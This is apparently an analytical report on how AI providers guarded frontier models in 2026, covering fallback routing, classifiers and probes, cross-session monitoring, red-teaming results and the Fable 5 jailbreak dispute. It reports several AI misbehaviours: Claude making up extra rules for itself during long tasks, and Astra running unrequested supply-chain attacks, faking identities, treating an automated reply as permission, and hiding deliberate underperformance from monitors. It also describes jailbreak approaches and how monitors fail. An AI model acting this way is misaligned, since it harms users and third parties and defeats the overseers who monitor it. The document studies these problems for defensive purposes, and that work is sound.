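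If that lag holds, the fallback can stay about half a year behind the frontier. Claude Mythos Preview was at the frontier in April 2026, so open models should have matched it between August and October. That should have given Anthropic some room to replace Opus 4.8 by November, but it didn't replace the model. The average lag may understate the delay in cybersecurity, or Anthropic may want a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. Half a year is also a large gap at this pace of improvement, since only two months separated Sol's failures from Astra's successes.

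Anthropic handled research that could speed up AI development differently. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in skills such as optimising the code that runs on AI chips, leaving it roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas. This shrinks ΔH without relying on a classifier. Anthropic says the change didn't affect related skills such as programming. But vetted users also miss out on those gains, because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model. This approach would therefore not suit cybersecurity, where Anthropic wants defenders to have the strongest tools it can offer.

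### OpenAI's move towards refusals

OpenAI started with automatic rerouting in February but now relies mainly on refusals. Its API rules for GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, the specialist models it rates High and Critical, do not include switching to a weaker model. A blocked request returns an error, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI can impose suspensions of up to seven days for suspicious activity, though it sends warnings and has a person review the case before suspending an individual end user.

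GPT-5.6 kept a fallback in ChatGPT and Codex only as an optional retry. OpenAI says its safeguards in Codex differ from those on the API, so we can't tell from the API rules whether Codex still switches anyone automatically. With Astra, the stricter rule for higher-risk accounts became part of the main model. According to OpenAI's safety page for Astra, the model learned to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from those users. In terms of the threshold rule, a suspicious account history raises p, and the model responds as it would to a riskier request.

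A provider that refuses flagged requests instead of diverting them should flag fewer. In the invented example, diverting a request to the older fallback is better than letting the main model answer once p exceeds 0.021%, but refusing is better than letting it answer only once p exceeds 0.1%. A provider without a fallback would therefore let the main model answer requests with p between those two figures, including a few harmful ones that a routing safeguard would divert. This is partly why it makes sense for OpenAI to invest in Astra's own refusals, which can protect against requests that the classifiers let through.

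### What testers could not measure

Routing also makes it hard to measure how good the main model is. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 in June. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over flagged tasks and the program noted the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. On the API, testers got refusals and had to decide whether to count them as failures or retry the tasks on Opus 4.8.

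Counting refusals as failures, rather than scoring the fallback model's answers, could change a result substantially. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, must have answered more than a third of the questions correctly. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers mostly other subjects, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

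Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, published a score for Fable 5 that included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8. About 8% of the tasks in its index had gone to Opus 4.8. The blended score put Fable 5 in first place, 3.5% above Opus 4.8 alone.

These results also give a rough measure of ΔU. On exam questions, a user whom Anthropic diverted to Opus 4.8 lost very little, since the combined system still came second. The difference was larger on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 mid-task, the pass rate was 17.6%, though this figure isn't directly comparable because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Even so, a user on a long project had good reason to mind a switch.

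Both scores are valid. The blended score is closer to what a customer gets, and the score without fallbacks is closer to what the main model does under its safeguards. To judge risk, testers also needed the main model's score with the safeguards off, which they couldn't get from the general public release. Any score that includes the safeguards can go out of date when Anthropic retunes a classifier, even if the model stays the same.

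### The safeguard that users could not see

The testers could at least find the switches in their logs. Fable 5's original safeguard against frontier model development, which secretly made answers worse, left no such trace. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the hidden restrictions on 10 June. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but users got no notice when the product enforced that rule.

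Anthropic argued for secrecy on the grounds that visible safeguards are easier to probe and so need more false positives. An attacker who sees a notice knows at once that the attempt has failed and can change the wording until the notice stops appearing. The provider then has to widen the safety margin so that requests that narrowly avoid triggering the classifier are still harmless. If the switch is silent, the attacker doesn't know which attempts reached the main model.

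The argument is sound but limited, because secrecy helps less when attackers can check the answer. Someone who asks for an exploit can run it to see whether it works. A biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to test a doubtful protocol, and someone training a language model could blame a poor result on many other causes. Secrecy also hurts honest users, who won't know to take their work elsewhere if they can't tell that an answer is worse than it should be.

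The episode was still causing suspicion in November. Users complained that Claude seemed to obstruct long machine-learning projects, and some concluded that Anthropic had trained it to sabotage them. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, denied this and said it had been wrong not to tell users about the June restrictions. He attributed part of the trouble to excessive caution. During a long task, he said, Claude makes up extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its internal work. For the time being, it advised users to ask Claude to review the rules it had set itself and drop the ones it no longer needed.

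## Whether a small classifier can follow a stronger model's work

The classifier that decides which requests go to the fallback model is often weaker than the fallback model. For example, Anthropic built a system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines an activation probe with a classifier based on the smaller Haiku 4.5. As main models improve, classifiers have to recognise danger in work they could not do themselves, such as a new way of modifying a virus or several days of engineering.

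### What the classifier has to recognise

Anthropic's launch tests for Mythos 5 show how wide the gap between a small classifier and a stronger model can be. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The company warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A small classifier very probably could not judge whether a proposed change to the shell would work.

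The same problem arises in cybersecurity. In AISI's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to get through the network's defences. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier test networks. A classifier trained on known attack techniques may not recognise a new one that the main model works out during the task.

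The classifier only has to decide whether the main model's work is risky, not whether it is correct. Recognising risky work is often much easier than doing it. For example, a small classifier can recognise and flag a conversation about redesigning a virus without knowing how to redesign one or whether the design would work.

The gap between the classifier and the model matters more when the provider wants finer distinctions. To separate gene therapy from weapons work, a classifier may need to know what a particular change does to a virus. If it can't tell, the provider can block both, as Anthropic did with nearly all biology in June 2026. A growing gap may therefore cause more false positives before it causes more misses. Blocking both fails when the dangerous work looks like something very common. Part of an attack program may resemble ordinary networking code, and no provider could send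 all networking code to a weaker model.

An activation probe narrows the gap between a small classifier and the main model by using the main model's abilities. If the main model's activations differ between a change that weakens a virus and one that helps it spread, the probe can learn that difference from labelled examples, even though it could not learn it from the text. Providers can also rebuild text-reading classifiers from newer small models. Both methods still require people to label examples of new dangers.

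### Whether stronger models make better classifiers

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested several classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the activations of the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with three language models that read the prompt and classified it: Flash itself, the weaker Flash-Lite and the stronger Pro.

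| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 6.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 7.0% |
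| New probe design, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 6.7% |

The last column covers short, harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Pro, the strongest model, missed nearly twice as many short attacks as Flash but flagged only half as many of these questions. It flagged requests less readily than Flash but was hardly any better at telling the two kinds apart. Flash was a good deal better at this than Flash-Lite, the weakest model. In the bell-curve model of classifier scores, harmful and harmless requests were about 1.9 standard deviations apart for Flash-Lite, 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro.

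The new probe did best on this measure, at about 2.9, although it is tiny compared with any of the language models. Much of its advantage may come from being trained on similar requests, whereas the language models had only a written instruction. The probe was weaker when the attacker's purpose emerged gradually over several turns, missing about twice as many of these attacks as Flash did. Sending the probe's least certain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash led to fewer errors than either made alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

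*The Oversight Gap* (2026), which tested nine language models as safety monitors, suggests that monitors often fail because nobody has told them what to look for. Even when the cases were fully distinguishable and a score of 100% was possible, the models fell short by 30 to 49 points. More capable models did not clearly do better, although with only nine models the study could have detected only a strong relationship. A program of about 20 lines achieved the maximum score. When seven of the models received a procedure to follow, their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

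This is encouraging for small classifiers, since writing a better policy is much easier than building a more capable model. But a better policy helps only with dangers the provider can describe. If the main model produces a new kind of attack, no one will have written an instruction to help a small classifier recognise it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) gives more reason for pessimism. It modelled how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one. The study measures ability in Elo, a rating scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% against the weaker player. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates fell further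 as the overseen system became stronger.

In Engels, the same gap in general ability produced success rates that differed by a factor of more than five, depending on the task. These rates aren't estimates of a misuse classifier's recall, because they come from games in which the stronger system is the overseer's opponent. When a user asks Fable for an exploit, the main model normally writes it openly, and the user is the one trying to deceive the classifier.

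### Long inputs and new main models

The largest failure in Google's tests came from long prompts. The researchers placed a harmful request at the start, near the end or at the very end of a huge amount of code. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of these attacks. The probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, and a request of 100 tokens makes up only about 0.01% of a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so the harmless code can easily outweigh it.

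Training the same probe on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. The new design avoided that extra compute. It averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage still counts however much code surrounds it. A long harmless prompt contains hundreds of thousands of windows, though, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. The new probe flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but a related design flagged 82%.

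Developers can therefore build a probe that needs little compute to find a harmful request hidden in a very long prompt. Following a harmful plan that develops across a prompt of that length is harder. These tests didn't measure that ability, because each attack was a complete request in one place.

When the main model changes, the provider can reuse a probe's labelled examples and design but has to refit its weights. Kramár and colleagues drew their main results from a single model, so those results don't show whether a probe rebuilt for a stronger successor would catch as much.

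Refitting a probe on old examples should restore its ability to catch familiar kinds of harm, since a stronger model probably represents those at least as clearly, but it won't help the probe catch kinds of harm missing from those examples. A text-reading classifier doesn't need refitting, but it may still get worse without anyone noticing, because a stronger model writes longer answers and uses methods the classifier has never seen. To check for these problems, a provider would have to test each classifier on the new model's answers to harmful requests instead of relying on results from the previous release.

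### Harm spread over many steps

Even a perfect classifier can't identify a harmful project from one step if that step would look identical in a harmless project. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of an agent that finds a paper, summarises a dataset, writes a script and suggests an experiment. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they may lead to something dangerous. The article argues that providers should judge the agent's plan as it evolves, and record its original objective, any changes to the plan and every tool it uses.

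Weak evidence from many steps can add up to strong evidence. Let the likelihood ratio L of a step be how many times more often that step occurs in harmful projects than in harmless ones. If the steps are independent, then

odds of harm after n steps = initial odds × L_1 × L_2 × … × L_n

Suppose one project in 100,000 is harmful and each step is twice as common in harmful projects as in harmless ones. Seeing one step raises the probability that the project is harmful from 0.001% to 0.002%, which is too low to justify a flag. The probability rises to about 1% after 10 such steps and about 57% after 17.

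The steps in a real project are rarely independent. Once a project involves growing viruses, a request for the right temperature adds almost no evidence, because anyone growing viruses needs to know it. A provider that multiplied the ratios as if the steps were independent would wrongly flag most virologists. A monitor therefore has to look for steps that don't fit the project's stated purpose, which requires some understanding of the work.

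Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much the earlier steps in a conversation help a monitor detect misuse. They used 582 conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, usually about seven, and an AI agent carries them out. With false positives limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor given only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one given the whole history caught 96%.

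A limit of 10% is generous. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, and users still complained. Recall would be lower, perhaps much lower, at a rate low enough for a product.

The researchers also measured when each monitor first raised a flag. They counted a flag as well timed only if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of its goal. In one conversation, that window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, to message 68, when it finishes stealing the data. The monitor with the highest recall raised a well-timed flag in 17% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early.

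Early flags still stop attacks, but many of them fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and similar steps occur in innocent projects. The monitors also responded to harmful requests that the agent had refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations on most models.

These experiments don't directly test a small classifier guarding a much stronger model. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of every conversation and was also the monitor in the main tests. Pramod and colleagues repeated some tests with other monitors but kept the same agent. They also caution that their benchmark doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who tries to evade the monitor.

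Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task over several sets of changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, but one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. They also cite Arike and others, who found that monitors often do better when they see less. A small model may miss important details in a long transcript, so a short list of suspicious events could work better.

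A running list also takes less compute. A monitor that rereads the entire history after every message processes about 125,000 messages in a 500-message session, roughly 250 times as many as if it read each message once. Providers can reduce this compute by storing the processed text, but it grows quickly with the length of the task.

### A single flag in a long coding session

Judging a whole session also matters for harmless users, because a routing safeguard can change the model in the middle of their work. Suppose a developer asks Fable 5.2 to replace the login system on a dental clinic's booking website, a job that takes 200 requests. For the first 120, the model reads the code, plans the change and rewrites most of the files. It then writes a test to check that the website rejects an expired login token. The classifier wrongly flags the test as an attempt to break in, and Opus 4.8 takes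 over.

Opus 4.8 can read the conversation and write the test. But the conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 unless the developer switches back, so the weaker model may handle the remaining 80 requests. Suppose Fable gets 99.5% of these requests right and Opus gets 98% right. The chance of finishing without a mistake is about 67% with Fable (0.995^80) and 20% with Opus (0.98^80). If Opus handled only the flagged request and Fable did the rest, the chance would be 66%.

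The figures are invented, but they show that nearly all the damage comes from staying on the weaker model. They also leave out some problems. Opus may not follow the plan Fable was halfway through, and a developer who misses the notice won't know to check the later work more carefully.

A monitor that properly considered the earlier messages would have good reason to clear the test. The developer supplied the source code, asked for a new login system and would want to know that it rejects expired tokens. This does not prove that the developer works for the clinic, but it makes an attack much less likely.

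### Connecting sessions and accounts

Harm can also be spread over several conversations or accounts, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect the connection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can take this form. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved login details stolen from business customers. A thief's individual requests may look normal, so the provider has to compare them with how the customer usually behaves.

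To make such comparisons, a provider has to keep the data for a while, which is why Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, automated systems review the stored prompts and answers, which Anthropic then deletes unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. In November 2026 the rule covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos versions. It did not cover Opus 5.5, although Anthropic considers that model capable enough to need fallbacks in cybersecurity and biology.

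Many businesses objected, because some had previously used Claude under zero data retention, which means the provider stores nothing after answering. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The headline overstates Anthropic's response, since thirty-day retention remained the default in November and only eligible customers could use the models under zero retention, for a limited time.

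Anthropic announced a longer-term replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This suits cases such as a bank employee losing a password. It would work less well if the customer were the attacker, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to everyone.

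In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its earlier checks for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays encrypted or on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account. OpenAI can therefore do more to stop a malicious customer than it could if alerts went only to the customer.

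Neither announcement gives a detection rate, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much misuse this kind of analysis catches. A routing classifier can stop an answer before the user receives it, whereas a pattern across ten sessions may become visible only after the main model has answered in nine of them. The provider can then suspend the account or apply a stricter threshold to its later requests, but it can't take back the earlier answers.

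Wider monitoring also makes mistakes more harmful. A false positive in one conversation gives the user a weaker answer, but a pattern wrongly identified across a month of work could affect a whole laboratory. Homeland Security Newswire warns that treating ordinary biomedical research as suspicious would push scientists towards less accountable tools. It recommends clear rules, limited retention and restricted access to the monitoring data.

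### Harmful steps that nobody requested

Routing is based on the assumption that the danger comes from the user, but a capable agent can also take harmful steps on its own while carrying out a legitimate task. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate paths to serious cyber harm, and says its safeguards for Astra have to cover both.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of the second danger. AISI placed OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they attacked software outside it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to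 deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then changed the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

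AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and noted that the standard safeguards are designed to block such actions. The results therefore describe the main model rather than the product most customers use, and don't show how many attacks the classifiers would have stopped. As a rough illustration, OpenAI measured a recall of 80.6% for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards on difficult cases. If safeguards with that recall were applied to Astra, an attack would still succeed in about 6% of runs, close to Sol's rate without classifiers. The real figure could be lower, because a long attack gives the classifiers several chances to catch it, or higher, if the steps look like the security work the user requested.

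AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on the real internet. But agents have also taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of an earlier AISI cybersecurity evaluation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

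OpenAI's own tests are more favourable to Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding offers fewer reasons to attack anyone than a security exercise does. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, which a more capable model is better able to finish, so GPT-5.5's clean record may partly reflect a lack of skill.

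A classifier that focuses on what the user asked for will miss many actions of this kind. Pramod and colleagues tested a related case, in which the user's request is innocent but a harmful instruction reaches the agent through an email or another tool. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a harmful conversation above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks scored 52%. The same model scored 98.5% when the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions, and its score on harm that a user had split into steps barely changed. Judging actions therefore looks like an easy improvement, though the researchers didn't test attacks that an agent starts without any outside instruction.

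Switching to the fallback model is also a poor response to an unrequested attack. An older model may be less likely to start one, but it would be continuing a conversation that contains the main model's plan and perhaps some half-finished steps. Switching models also won't undo a message the agent has already sent or code it has published. The system needs to stop the agent before it acts and ask a person. OpenAI's separate monitor for Astra is meant to do this when it pauses a task. OpenAI runs this monitoring on all of Astra's external work that involves tools, and says the monitoring uses a significant amount of compute.

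The gap in ability between monitor and model matters more in this setting, because the main model may be trying to avoid detection. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These tests resemble the games that Engels studied more than ordinary misuse does. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour when it instructed the model to evade its monitors, but according to a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

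## How well the safeguards have withstood attack over time

Developers and government institutes test safeguards by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. Since 2024, the best-protected systems have become much harder to break, even as the underlying models became more capable. The improvement is hard to quantify because testers have variously measured it in hours, dollars, computing time and success rates. Some of the clearest results also come from tests that left out the strongest attacks.

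### Tests before routing

UK AISI began evaluating frontier models in November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked. The jailbroken models answered prohibited questions nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new attack on the second. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In other areas, jailbreaks were often much easier to find, and some harmful requests were answered without a jailbreak. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so part of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than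 progress over time.

UK AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attack better. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, attributes robustness to investment rather than intelligence. A provider therefore can't expect a more capable main model to resist attack on its own. AISI warns that it may be easier to attack if the developer doesn't improve the monitors around it.

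Some of these testers had help that ordinary attackers lack. When AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions with some safeguards removed, internal policies and its monitors' written reasoning. Such access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so an outsider would probably take longer to find them.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's defences, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. They produced one with an automated system that repeatedly improved a less effective jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), and worked with both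 developers to mitigate them.

### The first tests of routing safeguards

After its earlier successes, AISI also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex that worked on most prohibited requests if the institute could keep retrying.

Fable 5 held up better in June 2026. Anthropic said at launch that participants in its bounty programme, which pays people for successful attacks, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI had made partial progress towards one.

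Outsiders began attacking the public version immediately. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, 0DIN, a bug-bounty company that tests models against known attacks, reports 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished. The count doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, since a jailbreak can work without being universal.

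Another attacker publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5 with prompts alone, but Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. 0DIN blames a viral jailbreak by the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator for the government action that followed, but Anthropic and the press trace that action to a report by Amazon researchers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

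Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

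According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, White House AI adviser David Sacks gave the government's reasons on X, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. Officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

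The news site Semafor reported a more alarming reason from unnamed sources, who said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and The Executive Brief repeats the report with caution.

Anthropic first responded that the order gave no specific details of the concern and that the jailbreak was narrow, according to AI News' *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight*. The company then tested other models on the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless.

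Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask.

The government and Anthropic could agree on what Amazon had found and still disagree about what it implied. The government saw a successful bypass within three days of launch as a reason to doubt the rest of the safeguard, which guarded a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic thought a wide safety margin made this kind of bypass both likely and harmless.

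Anthropic has the stronger argument if minor bypasses are common. Suppose testers can find a minor bypass in every system that has a serious weakness, but also in 90% of systems that don't. Finding one then multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The government's caution is easier to defend as a response to the stakes than as a response to the bypass itself. The government had little time to find out whether the technique could be extended to real attacks, and most of the evidence that it couldn't came from the company selling the model.

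Semafor's report, if true, would make the case more urgent but wouldn't settle it. A hostile group would have gained very little from the technique if it only got what it could have gotten from Haiku 4.5.

### What the retraining changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

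The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in writing that weeks of negotiation had brought significant progress. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. One person quoted by Axios had already called the order a de facto licensing regime.

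The retrained classifier probably did little to reduce danger, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities. Its main effect on security was to show that Anthropic could close a reported gap within about two and a half weeks. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities. Users could then probably do some of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do, although writing exploits was still not allowed.

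### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute was hard to resolve partly because companies and officials had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

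Anthropic calculates the level from four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up such an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
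- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance when the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would be CJS-0 however easy the technique was to repeat.

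Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of assessment, so the same finding scores lower as other models catch up, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example.

A technique's score can also rise. A technique that gets today's main model to write an exploit any model could write is CJS-0, but if it still works on next year's model, it might produce an exploit that no other model could write. A provider therefore has to reassess jailbreaks that once scored zero whenever it releases a stronger model.

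Adding the scores can also give a more dangerous technique a lower total. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A public technique that takes no skill but gives attackers only a slight advantage could score 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 4 on each of the other two, a total of 12. A secret technique that gives expert-level help might score 4, 3, 2 and 0, a total of 9. The first is more likely to be used soon, but the second could do far more damage if it leaked. Reviewers would have to correct for this by using their power to raise a level.

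The draft also leaves it unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as an available tool. If it does, one company's poor safeguards make every other company's jailbreaks look less serious. That may describe the risk accurately, but it would weaken the case for fixing those jailbreaks.

OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep teams on call around the clock to deal with new findings, and Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

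### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' flagship models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, then 500 expert-guided ones. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

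| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack. The Opus 4.8 result matters for routing because that model answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifier blocks. If one of these attacks triggered the classifier, it would go to a second model that had also withstood all of them.

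Newer models were not always safer. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found at least as many in the newer version as in the older one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences and says that developers with weaker results could close the gaps with publicly described methods.

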